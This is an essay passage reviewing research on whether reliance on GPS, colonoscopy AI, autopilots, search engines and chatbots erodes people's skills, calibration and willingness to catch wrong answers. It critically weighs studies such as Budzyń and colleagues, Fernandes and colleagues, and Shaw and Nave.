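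People with more lifetime GPS use made more mistakes on the first test after the switch. In a second maze, they noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps. These links were weak. The correlation was −0.22 for both the mistakes and the maps, which means that GPS use accounts for about 5% of the variation between people on each measure. Dahmani and Bohbot compared three measures of GPS habits with 11 maze scores, and nine of the 33 correlations were statistically significant. That is more than chance would usually produce, but the correlations don't show whether GPS weakens spatial memory or people with weak spatial memory use GPS more.

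Three years later, 13 of the 50 came back for another test. Those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined most at drawing maps (estimate −0.52, confidence interval −0.79 to −0.21). Following the same people over time is a better design, but all 13 used GPS, so there were no non-users to compare them with. In a group that small, two or three unusual people can also create a strong correlation.

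Dahmani and Bohbot argued that GPS was the cause, because heavy users rated their own sense of direction no lower than other people rated theirs. But those ratings were a poor guide to ability. They were unrelated to performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but made more mistakes after the switch. A driver with a bad memory for places could easily rely on GPS without knowing their memory was bad.

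A much larger study, *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024), found no significant association between GPS reliance and navigation performance. More than 800 Americans answered nearly the same questionnaire about GPS reliance and steered a boat through a phone game that predicts how well people find their way in real places. However, they studied a map before each level, so the game may not detect a weakness in learning a place by moving through it.

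Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS Use and Navigation Ability*, pooled 18 studies and found that people who use GPS more have poorer mental maps and a poorer opinion of their sense of direction. According to Hedrih (2024), in *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction*, the differences were slight, and there was no significant link in the pooled studies between GPS use and the ability to find one's way. Miola and colleagues rated 69% of the studies they reviewed as at high risk of bias. People fairly clearly learn less about a route when a device guides them along it, but it is much less clear that years of this make them worse navigators.

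Even if people do lose some memory for routes, that is very different from losing the ability to reason. Dahmani and Bohbot also gave participants standard tests of verbal memory, memory for a drawing and non-verbal intelligence. The average scores of the 13 who returned three years later had not changed. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a small decline, but nothing in these results suggests that drivers who stop building mental maps get worse at following an argument.

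People who rely on satellite navigation may get worse at noticing a bad route. Inuit travellers in northern Canada traditionally find their way by wind, snowdrifts and stars. Dahmani and Bohbot point out that the direct line on a GPS screen is rarely the best route there, because it takes no account of safety. Only a traveller who knows the land can see what is wrong with that line before following it.

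### Colonoscopies in Poland

The most discussed case of possible deskilling involves doctors who use AI to look for growths in the bowel. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

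Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the AI was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

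The researchers had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, the season and a different mix of patients as possible explanations. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' sex and for whether they were over 60, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come in.

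The doctors' workload changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with more patients may look less carefully, and people from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

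Budzyń and colleagues also reported that on days with AI, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without AI before the system arrived. Randomised trials, by contrast, have generally found that AI raises detection. The researchers concluded that exposure to AI had made the doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, and that past trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with weakened doctors. A simpler explanation is that the patients who came that winter had fewer adenomas.

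The drop was also uneven. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as often happens after an unusually good period, with or without AI. The doctors still found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

Even if the drop is real, disuse is an odd explanation for it, because the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and people with decades of practice are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect instead that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which physicians reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support, and another in which people's eyes moved less during a colonoscopy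 with AI. Bad habits of attention can do as much damage as forgotten knowledge, but they may be quicker to correct.

### Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The researchers counted how many of the doctors' 5,013 colonoscopies revealed a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

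| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might be temporary, because the Polish doctors' unaided rate fell while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Alternatively, AI may have caused no loss in either country.

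The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a rate as low as about 23%, which would be a drop almost as large as the Polish one. The measure leaves out growths smaller than 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors were missing. The inexperienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Like the Polish study, this one had no parallel group without AI.

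*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese hospital that had put AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at it improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but cautions that it comes from a single hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI system.

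*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, reports that doctors without AI found significantly more large adenomas, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of doctors with AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths, but the hospital did not assign patients at random, so there may be another reason. If the letter is right, the problem arises while the AI is on, so it is not deskilling, and a hospital that tracked only the overall detection rate would miss it.

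The drop in the Polish study has many possible causes besides AI, and two other studies found no decline, so Lenharo's claim that the study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities" is too strong.

### Pilots

Airline pilots have worked with autopilots and flight computers for decades, so they may tell us more about long disuse. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied the level of automation. Even pilots who said they seldom practised could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures.

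In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did.

Neither team tested the same pilots before and after years of flying with automation, and long-haul and short-haul pilots differ in other ways besides how often they land. Still, recognising a failed instrument means judging a machine, and in Casner's simulator that skill held up less well than the physical skill of flying.

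### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this could happen in any automated workplace. Designers automate a job partly because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. The operator's remaining job is usually to watch the system and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching a system in which almost nothing happens. They are also out of practice when they have to take over, and handling an unusual failure takes more skill than normal operation.

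A plant operator who deals with 50 faults a year by hand would get only one a year if new controls handled 98% of them automatically. That fault would likely be a hard one, since the controls would take care of the easy ones. If the controls improved further, the operator might go five years without a fault. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. She also noticed that the first people to supervise automation had learned by doing the work themselves, which their successors would not have done.

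Some backup skills stop mattering. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Chehade says that 15 or 20 years later, these surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

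But surgeons in that position still had to recognise complications, so they lost one way of fixing a problem but kept the ability to notice it. In everyday use, forgetting a skill matters mainly when the tool is missing, and people can tell when it is. An autopilot sets off an alarm when it disconnects, but a parent who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot has no such warning and needs the skill at a moment that seems routine. Better AI makes these moments rarer, which also makes it harder to be ready for them.

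### Drills

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or training them on simulators where that was impractical. Airlines regularly send pilots back to the simulator. For doctors, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study it discusses, recommend scheduled "AI-off" practice and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without AI. They accept doctors spending less effort on spotting growths and more on deciding which ones matter, provided that hospitals preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or misleading.

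Some evidence suggests that practice helps preserve skills. Haslbeck and Hoermann's pilots flew better if they had flown recently, and the Japanese doctors, who kept working in rooms without AI, maintained their detection rate. But the Polish doctors also had plenty of days without AI. If AI caused their decline, those days did not prevent it. Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

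One possible reason is that doctors working without AI get practice but no feedback, because nobody points out the adenomas they miss. AI could provide that feedback if doctors inspected a stretch of bowel first and saw the AI's marks afterwards. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but they studied only six doctors, so the evidence is weak.

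Drills also have to match the skill people want to keep. A doctor who works without AI on Fridays practises finding adenomas, but not judging the AI. To practise that, the doctor could watch recordings in which the AI missed a growth or marked a harmless fold, say where it went wrong, and then see the answer. This would still cover only known mistakes. Bainbridge had the same reservation about simulators, because they can't be programmed with failures nobody has thought of.

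## Mistaking the tool's knowledge for one's own

A parent who can still multiply, or a doctor who can still spot an adenoma, also has to decide when to use the skill. Nobody checks everything, so people rely on a rough sense of whether they already have the right answer. Psychologists call this sense a feeling of knowing, and it is one form of metacognition, or judging one's own thinking.

The feeling of knowing something depends partly on how easily an answer comes to mind. Most people can name the capital of France at once and see no reason to look it up. Many hesitate over the capital of Kazakhstan, so they check. Relying on this feeling works fairly well because answers that come quickly from memory tend to be right.

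People who use an AI tool may credit themselves with its knowledge and believe they understand something they could not explain without it. They may also credit the tool with knowledge it lacks. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) argues that fluent AI answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally make people check. Both errors lead to less checking, but people who overrate themselves need to try the task without the tool, while people who overrate the tool need to see it fail.

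### The Google effect

Psychologists were studying how people use search engines long before chatbots became common. In *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported four experiments on what people remember when a computer can store the information for them.

In the first experiment, students answered easy or hard trivia questions and then pressed a key to show whether a word was blue or red. After hard questions, they were slower to identify the color of words about computers, such as "Google" or "modem". A word distracts people more if it is already on their mind, so the researchers concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think of the internet.

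The other three experiments tested memory. In the second, people typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who believed it would save the statements later recalled fewer than those who believed it would erase them. Asking people to remember the statements made no significant difference. The pattern was similar in the third experiment, where people only had to recognise the statements. In the fourth, the computer supposedly saved each statement in a folder with a generic name such as "Facts" or "Items", and people remembered the folder more often than the statement.

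The colour experiment has not replicated. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated it with 234 people in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science* (2018) and found no significant effect. Sparrow objected that they had shown each word too often, had asked people to memorise one number per block of words instead of a new number for each word, and had kept computer terms from 2006. Hesselmann changed all three in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (2020) and still found no effect. After hard questions, people took 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to other words.

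Neither team repeated the memory experiments, which have replicated better. Schooler and Storm found that people remembered saved information less well, but only if they had already seen that the computer really kept what it saved. In *Internet use, users, and cognition* (2023), Nagam tested 20 middle-school pupils, who recalled about 25% of the statements they expected to lose and 14% of those they expected to keep. The evidence that people remember folders better than the statements saved in them is weaker. When Nagam gave 22 pupils a hint for both the statement and its folder, they recalled 31% of the statements and 35% of the folders, which is no real difference. According to Nagam, the original experiment had given a hint only for the folders.

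Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate average effect. But the average means little, because the comparisons include brain scans and ratings of one's own intelligence as well as memory tests. The effects range from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations, and an effect of 4.38 would put the average member of one group ahead of practically everyone in the other. They also left out unpublished work, and null results often go unpublished. They write that people who know more are less susceptible, which would matter a lot for judging AI, but they don't list prior knowledge among the factors they report testing.

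So people probably remember less of what they expect to find again, but the internet may have little to do with it. The British Psychological Society pointed out that Sparrow's participants never went online, and that writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had the same effect. Forgetting a fact also does little harm to judgement if people know they have forgotten it, because they can look it up.

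### Searching and feeling knowledgeable

In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil ran nine experiments to test whether people know what they don't know. Some people searched online for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zip works, while others answered without help. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics, such as the weather or American history. The people who had searched rated themselves higher, although their searches had taught them nothing about those topics.

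Struggling to explain a zip might have lowered the other group's ratings, so Fisher and colleagues ran a version in which both groups read the same explanations for a similar time, but only one group had to search for them. The searchers still rated themselves higher, even when the researchers made it clear that the rating was about knowledge in their own heads. Searching did not raise people's ratings on questions about their own lives, which a search engine can't answer, so a general boost in confidence doesn't explain the effect. The effect also appeared when the search found nothing useful, which suggests that it comes from the act of searching.

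*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the result in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than did people who read the explanations without searching.

This is fairly good evidence that people can mistake having access to knowledge for having the knowledge themselves. But the participants only rated themselves. Nobody tested whether people who overrate themselves in this way become less likely to check a claim, or how long the effect lasts.

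### Calibration, and logic problems with ChatGPT

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Suppose someone answers ten quiz questions and is 70% sure of each answer. If seven are right, the person is well calibrated. If only four are right, the person is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

People can be perfectly calibrated and still not know which answers to check. The person who got seven out of ten right was equally sure of every answer, so they have no idea which three to look up. To know that, they would have to be more confident about their right answers than about their wrong ones.

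*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people reasoned with AI with how well they thought they had done. In the study, 246 Americans attempted 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test and had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per problem. On average, they solved 13.0 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people working without AI averaged 9.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so people would have done slightly better by copying its answers every time.

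The second experiment, which had its own control group and offered a bonus for accurate estimates, makes it hard to believe that AI made people overconfident, as the paper suggests. People with ChatGPT solved 13.3 problems and thought they had solved 17.1. People without it solved 9.7 and thought they had solved 13.6. Both groups therefore overestimated by almost four problems. They were also about equally bad at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the person was more confident in the right one 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it, where guessing would give 50%.

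People also did not seem to mistake ChatGPT's ability for their own. In the first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues asked them before and after the task how many problems they would solve without AI. The average was 11.6 both times. That was probably too high, but working on 20 problems with ChatGPT had not raised it. People did overrate ChatGPT, which they thought would solve 17.7 problems on its own. Their estimate of 16.5 for themselves and ChatGPT together makes sense if they mostly trusted its answers, and 59% of them described doing something close to that.

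*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) gives a reason to expect AI users to become confused about their own ability. People usually judge their ability by their work, and with AI a novice can produce work that looks like an expert's. This confusion could well develop over months of use, especially in people who rarely work without the tool. A single session of about 40 minutes, in which nobody learned their score, would not reveal it.

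The evidence from learners is mixed. The Turkish pupils who practised with the tutor overestimated how they had done on the exam, but adults in the British fractions trial underestimated their scores when Maier and colleagues asked them to predict how they would do on the six-problem test without AI. Those who had practised with the plain assistant scored about half a problem more than they predicted, and those who had practised without AI scored about one problem more. The difference between the two groups is small enough that it could be chance.

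People who said they knew more about the technical side of AI overestimated their scores by more in both of Fernandes's experiments. This is only weak evidence for the worrying possibility that learning about AI makes people worse at judging their work with it. The correlations were only about 0.2, and participants rated their own knowledge. Someone who exaggerates their knowledge may exaggerate their test score too. Fernandes and colleagues did not give the questionnaire to the people who worked without AI, so they could not check whether people who claim to know more about AI are overconfident in general.

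### Film details that the AI got wrong

In Fernandes's experiments ChatGPT was right about two thirds of the time, so trusting it was reasonable. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's accuracy gave people no such reason to trust it. The researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian cartoon *Momo*. People could always decline to answer. Some could ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it was nearly always wrong on these questions. Language models learn mostly from text, and online text rarely mentions such details.

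When no money was at stake, people without AI answered about 27% of the questions correctly, and people with it about 9%. In one experiment, people without AI said "I don't know" or left the answer blank 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people with AI. In a different experiment, which measured confidence, people without AI were well calibrated: on average they were 30% confident and were right 28% of the time. People with AI were 76% confident and were right 10% of the time. Shaw and Nave likewise found that access to AI made people more confident even when the AI was wrong.

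People who had the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so it did more than fill gaps in their knowledge. Some of them must have given up a correct answer, or one they could have reached, for the AI's wrong one. This is unusual, because in older research on advice, people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion.

Marcoccia and colleagues then paid people 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Saying "I don't know" cost nothing, so people could expect to gain from answering only if they were more than 50% sure. In the experiment that measured confidence, payment raised accuracy with AI from 10% to 17%, and people asked the AI for help slightly less often. But they still said "I don't know" only 2% of the time, compared with 21% for people without AI. At those rates, someone with AI would lose about 38 cents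 on six questions, and someone without it would lose about 8 cents.

Reminding people of the payment at every question helped a little more, raising "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8% among people with AI and from 32% to 41% among people without it. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries do in search results.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people require less certainty before committing themselves when an answer is fluent. A simpler explanation, consistent with the confidence ratings, is that participants required as much certainty as ever but trusted the AI too much. Paid participants with AI were 74% confident on average, and anyone that confident should answer under those rules. If they did trust the AI too much, showing people where it fails would do more good than urging them to be humble about their own knowledge.

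Because the experiments used a model that was usually wrong, they are good at detecting misplaced trust but can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary life. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. If a tool is right 95% of the time, people who stop saying "I don't know" are mostly correct to do so. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people would stop saying it as readily with a reliable model.

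Participants never saw the model's name, and many had presumably used better models. Confidence of 76% would be about right for a chatbot that answers three in four questions correctly. Their mistake was not realising that these particular questions were the kind an AI gets wrong, and only someone who knew how language models learn had much chance of working that out.

### When it is enough to know where to look

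Remembering where to find a fact can be a better use of memory than remembering the fact. Few people know their friends' phone numbers any more, and they have lost very little. Storing information elsewhere can also help people remember other things. *Responsible remembering and forgetting as contributors to memory for important information* cites several experiments in which people who could store some material in a reliable place remembered more of the rest. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, people chose which word pairs to save. They recalled the saved pairs less well than the others when they couldn't use what they had saved, but just as well when they could.

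Relying on an external store of information works when the store is reliable, available when people need it, and returns what they put in. Schooler and Storm's participants seem to have taken reliability into account, since they forgot only what they had reason to think was safely stored. But people are not very good at noticing when a store has changed. In experiments by Risko and colleagues, participants often didn't notice that someone had altered the information they had saved, and they came to remember the false version.

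Remembering that a chatbot can answer a question is riskier than remembering that a medicine's dose is on the package leaflet. The leaflet gives the same dose every time a parent opens it, but a chatbot composes a new answer each time, and the answer may depend on how the parent words the question.

People also need to remember some facts to realise when they should look something up. A parent can safely forget the exact dose of a child's medicine, but needs a rough idea of the usual amount to notice when an answer should be checked against the leaflet.

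## How often people catch a wrong answer

A rough idea of the right answer helps only if people compare it with the tool's answer. *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) tested whether people do this by giving American students an on-screen calculator that showed false results for some sums. The students thought they were trying out a tutoring program.

### A rigged calculator

In the first of three studies by LaCour and colleagues, 120 students had a calculator that added 15% to the answers to two of six problems. It gave the age in 1994 of someone born in 1942 as 60 instead of 52, and $6,766 divided by 12 as 648 instead of about 564. Students counted as suspicious if they overruled the calculator with the correct answer or re-entered the calculation. Among those who used the calculator, 20 of 94 (21%) were suspicious of the age and 8 of 109 (7%) of the division. These figures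 may overstate suspicion, because they include any student who re-entered the calculation, saw the same false answer and accepted it. At the end of the study, only four of the 120 students reported any suspicion.

The researchers tried larger errors in pilot tests, but only an error of 120% made many more students suspicious. They used that error size in the second study and added two answers that broke basic rules of arithmetic. The third study repeated the second with a prize for good performance.

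| Sum | False answer | Suspicious, no prize | Suspicious, prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

In all three studies, students who scored higher on numeracy tests were better at noticing when the calculator's answer made no sense, although they used it just as often as other students, even for easy sums. This is evidence that knowing a subject helps people catch a tool's mistakes, but it is only a correlation, and numerate students may also be more careful in general.

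Half the students saw the first two problems as plain sums, and the other half saw them as short stories. In the story version, the first problem was about the age of the student's grandmother. The stories made students much more suspicious when the error was 120%, but had no clear effect when it was 15%. That makes sense, because many grandmothers are 60 but hardly any are 114. A familiar setting helps when the wrong answer conflicts with something people already know, as Sperber and colleagues' account of vigilance would predict.

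The prize was a draw for $5 gift cards among the top 15% of students. Those who could win it did better on the numeracy tests, but they were no more suspicious of the calculator. LaCour and colleagues distinguish between checking on purpose, such as by estimating the answer first, and happening to notice something odd. Earlier research had found that students rarely estimate. A prize can make them work harder at the problems, but if nothing about an answer looks odd, they may see no reason to check it. Larger payments might still work, though, since the prize was very small and the researchers offered it to a later group of students, not to a random half of the same group.

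### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people with a chatbot that deserved much less trust than a calculator. The questions came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind more easily than the right one. In a typical question of this type, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, the notebook costs $2 more than the pen, and people have to work out the price of the pen. Many people think of 20 cents, but then the notebook would cost $2.20 and the two together $2.40. The right answer is 10 cents. People can check the tempting answer within seconds, so accepting it from a chatbot is a clear case of overreliance.

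Across three experiments, 1,372 people each answered seven questions. Most could consult GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right, while those who had it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. Those with access were also more confident in their answers (77%, compared with 65% for people without it), and their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot happened to give them more wrong answers.

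Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it. However, they didn't measure how much people scrutinized the answers. They counted everyone who gave the chatbot's wrong answer as having surrendered, including anyone who thought hard about the explanation and found it convincing.

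The figure of 80% also exaggerates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway, and more than half of the answers from people without the chatbot were wrong. A better measure is how many right answers people lost because of wrong advice. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points over all the questions, but people consulted the chatbot on only 53% of them. If the chatbot made no difference when people didn't consult it, they lost about 27 right answers for every 100 times they got wrong advice from it (14.3 divided by 0.53). By the same calculation, they gained about 46 for every 100 times they got right advice. A loss of 27 in 100 is still large for questions that people could have checked so easily.

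### Time limits, payment and feedback

Discernment, the gap between the two rates of following, was only 13 percentage points in the first experiment. The other two experiments tested whether discernment depends on people's circumstances.

| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
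| Second, 30 seconds a question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

The difference between the timed and untimed groups could be chance, and some people may have read a right answer but run out of time before entering it, so the negative number does not mean that people in a hurry prefer wrong advice. Time pressure also made the chatbot more useful when it was right. People with 30 seconds got 33% right on questions without the chatbot. Those who consulted it at least twice got 71% right when its answer was correct, but only 12% when it was wrong.

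In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. That group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. Shaw and Nave did not test payment and feedback separately, but feedback probably mattered more. Payment alone did not help LaCour's students and only slightly helped people asking about film details, whereas feedback quickly showed people that this chatbot was often wrong. Outside an experiment, people seldom find out so soon whether an answer was right, if they find out at all.

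Payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general but did not reduce the damage from a wrong chatbot answer. People who had both got 64% right without the chatbot and 46% when it gave them a wrong answer. In the other group, wrong answers reduced accuracy from 42% to 31%.

Over all three experiments, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while people with higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) were less likely to. An increase of one standard deviation in trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer, rather than correcting it, by about four. But Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, and people may have rated the chatbot more highly because they had just relied on it. People who did well on the intelligence test may have rejected wrong answers because they could solve the puzzles alone,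 rather than because they were more sceptical.

### When it pays to follow the AI

Following advice this readily may be a reasonable policy, depending on how often the AI is right. Let p be the probability that it is right. Its users accept its right answers at rate c and its wrong ones at rate w. When they reject an answer, they work alone and are right with probability h. Their accuracy is then:

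p[c + (1 − c)h] + (1 − p)(1 − w)h

The first part covers the questions the AI gets right, where users can accept the answer or reach it themselves. The second covers the questions it gets wrong, where users have to reject the answer and then solve the problem.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, users accepted the AI's answer 93% of the time when it was right (c = 0.93) and 80% of the time when it was wrong (w = 0.80). Working alone, they were right 46% of the time (h = 0.46). With these values, users are right 96% of the time when the AI is right and 9% of the time when it is wrong. They do better with the AI than alone as long as its accuracy, p, is above about 0.42, so even an AI that is wrong more often than it is right can help them. But when the AI is wrong, users also end up with a wrong answer about 91% of the time. They accept the AI's error in 80% of cases, and in another 11%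 they reject it and then make their own mistake.

The formula simplifies in several ways. It assumes that people always consult the AI, but Shaw and Nave's participants did so about half the time. It lets people reject a right answer and then arrive at it again, which can't happen if "accepting" means giving the same answer as the AI. Removing this possibility raises the break-even point only to 0.44. The formula also assumes that people who reject an answer are no better than average at the puzzles. When participants in the three experiments rejected a wrong answer, they got the question right about 74% of the time, so they ended up with a wrong answer after about 80% of the chatbot's errors, not 91%. In ordinary use, the formula could instead underestimate how often this happens, because an AI may make most of its mistakes on questions that its users can't answer either.

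If the AI is right 95% of the time and people treat it as they did in the first experiment, it gets 50 out of 1,000 questions wrong, and its users correct about 5 of these. But they also reject some of its 950 right answers and end up wrong on about 36 of them. They finish with 919 right answers, when copying everything would have given them 950. At these rates, copying gives more right answers once the AI is right more than about 71% of the time. For people with the judgement of the paid group in the third experiment, that threshold is about 91%. Someone who only wants correct answers and is not good at spotting errors will often do better to accept a good AI's answers.

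If nobody checks answers, errors go unnoticed until they cause visible harm. Part of the problem is that the person who checks spends the time and other people get most of the benefit. Suppose checking an answer takes two minutes and reliably prevents an error that would waste an hour. If one answer in ten is wrong, a check saves six minutes on average, which is more than it takes. If one in 100 is wrong, it saves only 36 seconds. But if 50 people are about to get the same answer and one person's check could warn them all, then even at that lower error rate it saves an average of half an hour in total.

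Weak judges could still find errors if somebody pooled their judgements. At the rates in the first experiment, if 1,000 people asked the same question, about 200 would reject a wrong answer and about 70 would reject a right one. A company that could see those totals would know which answers to examine, but people usually reject an answer by writing something else, so nobody counts the rejections. A single rejection is much less useful. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, only about 13% of the answers that people reject would be wrong. Pooling also requires people to have some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the participants who had 30 seconds per question showed no sign of this.

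### Rare errors

The formula's most doubtful assumption is that people would accept wrong answers at the same rate from an AI that was nearly always right, when they would probably accept a larger share. People who decide that checking isn't worth two minutes will miss every error, and there is evidence that even people who keep looking miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

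Research on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself, has found much the same. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) summarises this research as finding that people barely examine the output of a system that seems competent, even when it conflicts with what they know. Bainbridge's plant operators had a similar problem because they had to watch controls that almost never failed. LaCour's students may be the best example, because they had presumably used calculators for years without seeing one get a sum wrong.

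Still, the chatbot experiments provide little evidence about how often people catch rare errors. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues' was nearly always wrong. Frequent errors are more practical to study, because a test with realistically rare ones would need hundreds of questions per person or a very large number of people.

As in the nurse example, better AI can leave people with fewer wrong answers even if they stop checking. That is an improvement as long as the remaining errors aren't far more serious than the ones avoided. But people who no longer correct any errors would be slow to notice if a later version got worse.

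### Surveys of everyday use

Seven laboratory puzzles are a poor guide to how people treat AI at work or in their degree courses, so some researchers have asked people about their habits instead.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) draws on 936 examples of AI use from 319 people who do office and other information work. All of them had used AI tools at work at least once a week, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025). People with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own skills reported more. Lee and colleagues also found that critical thinking shifted toward verifying information, fitting the AI's answers into the work and overseeing the task.

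Optimists would expect that change, but nobody tested whether the workers' verification caught any errors. Thinking less is not always bad. Someone who has AI correct the commas in an email may reasonably trust it and give the result very little thought.

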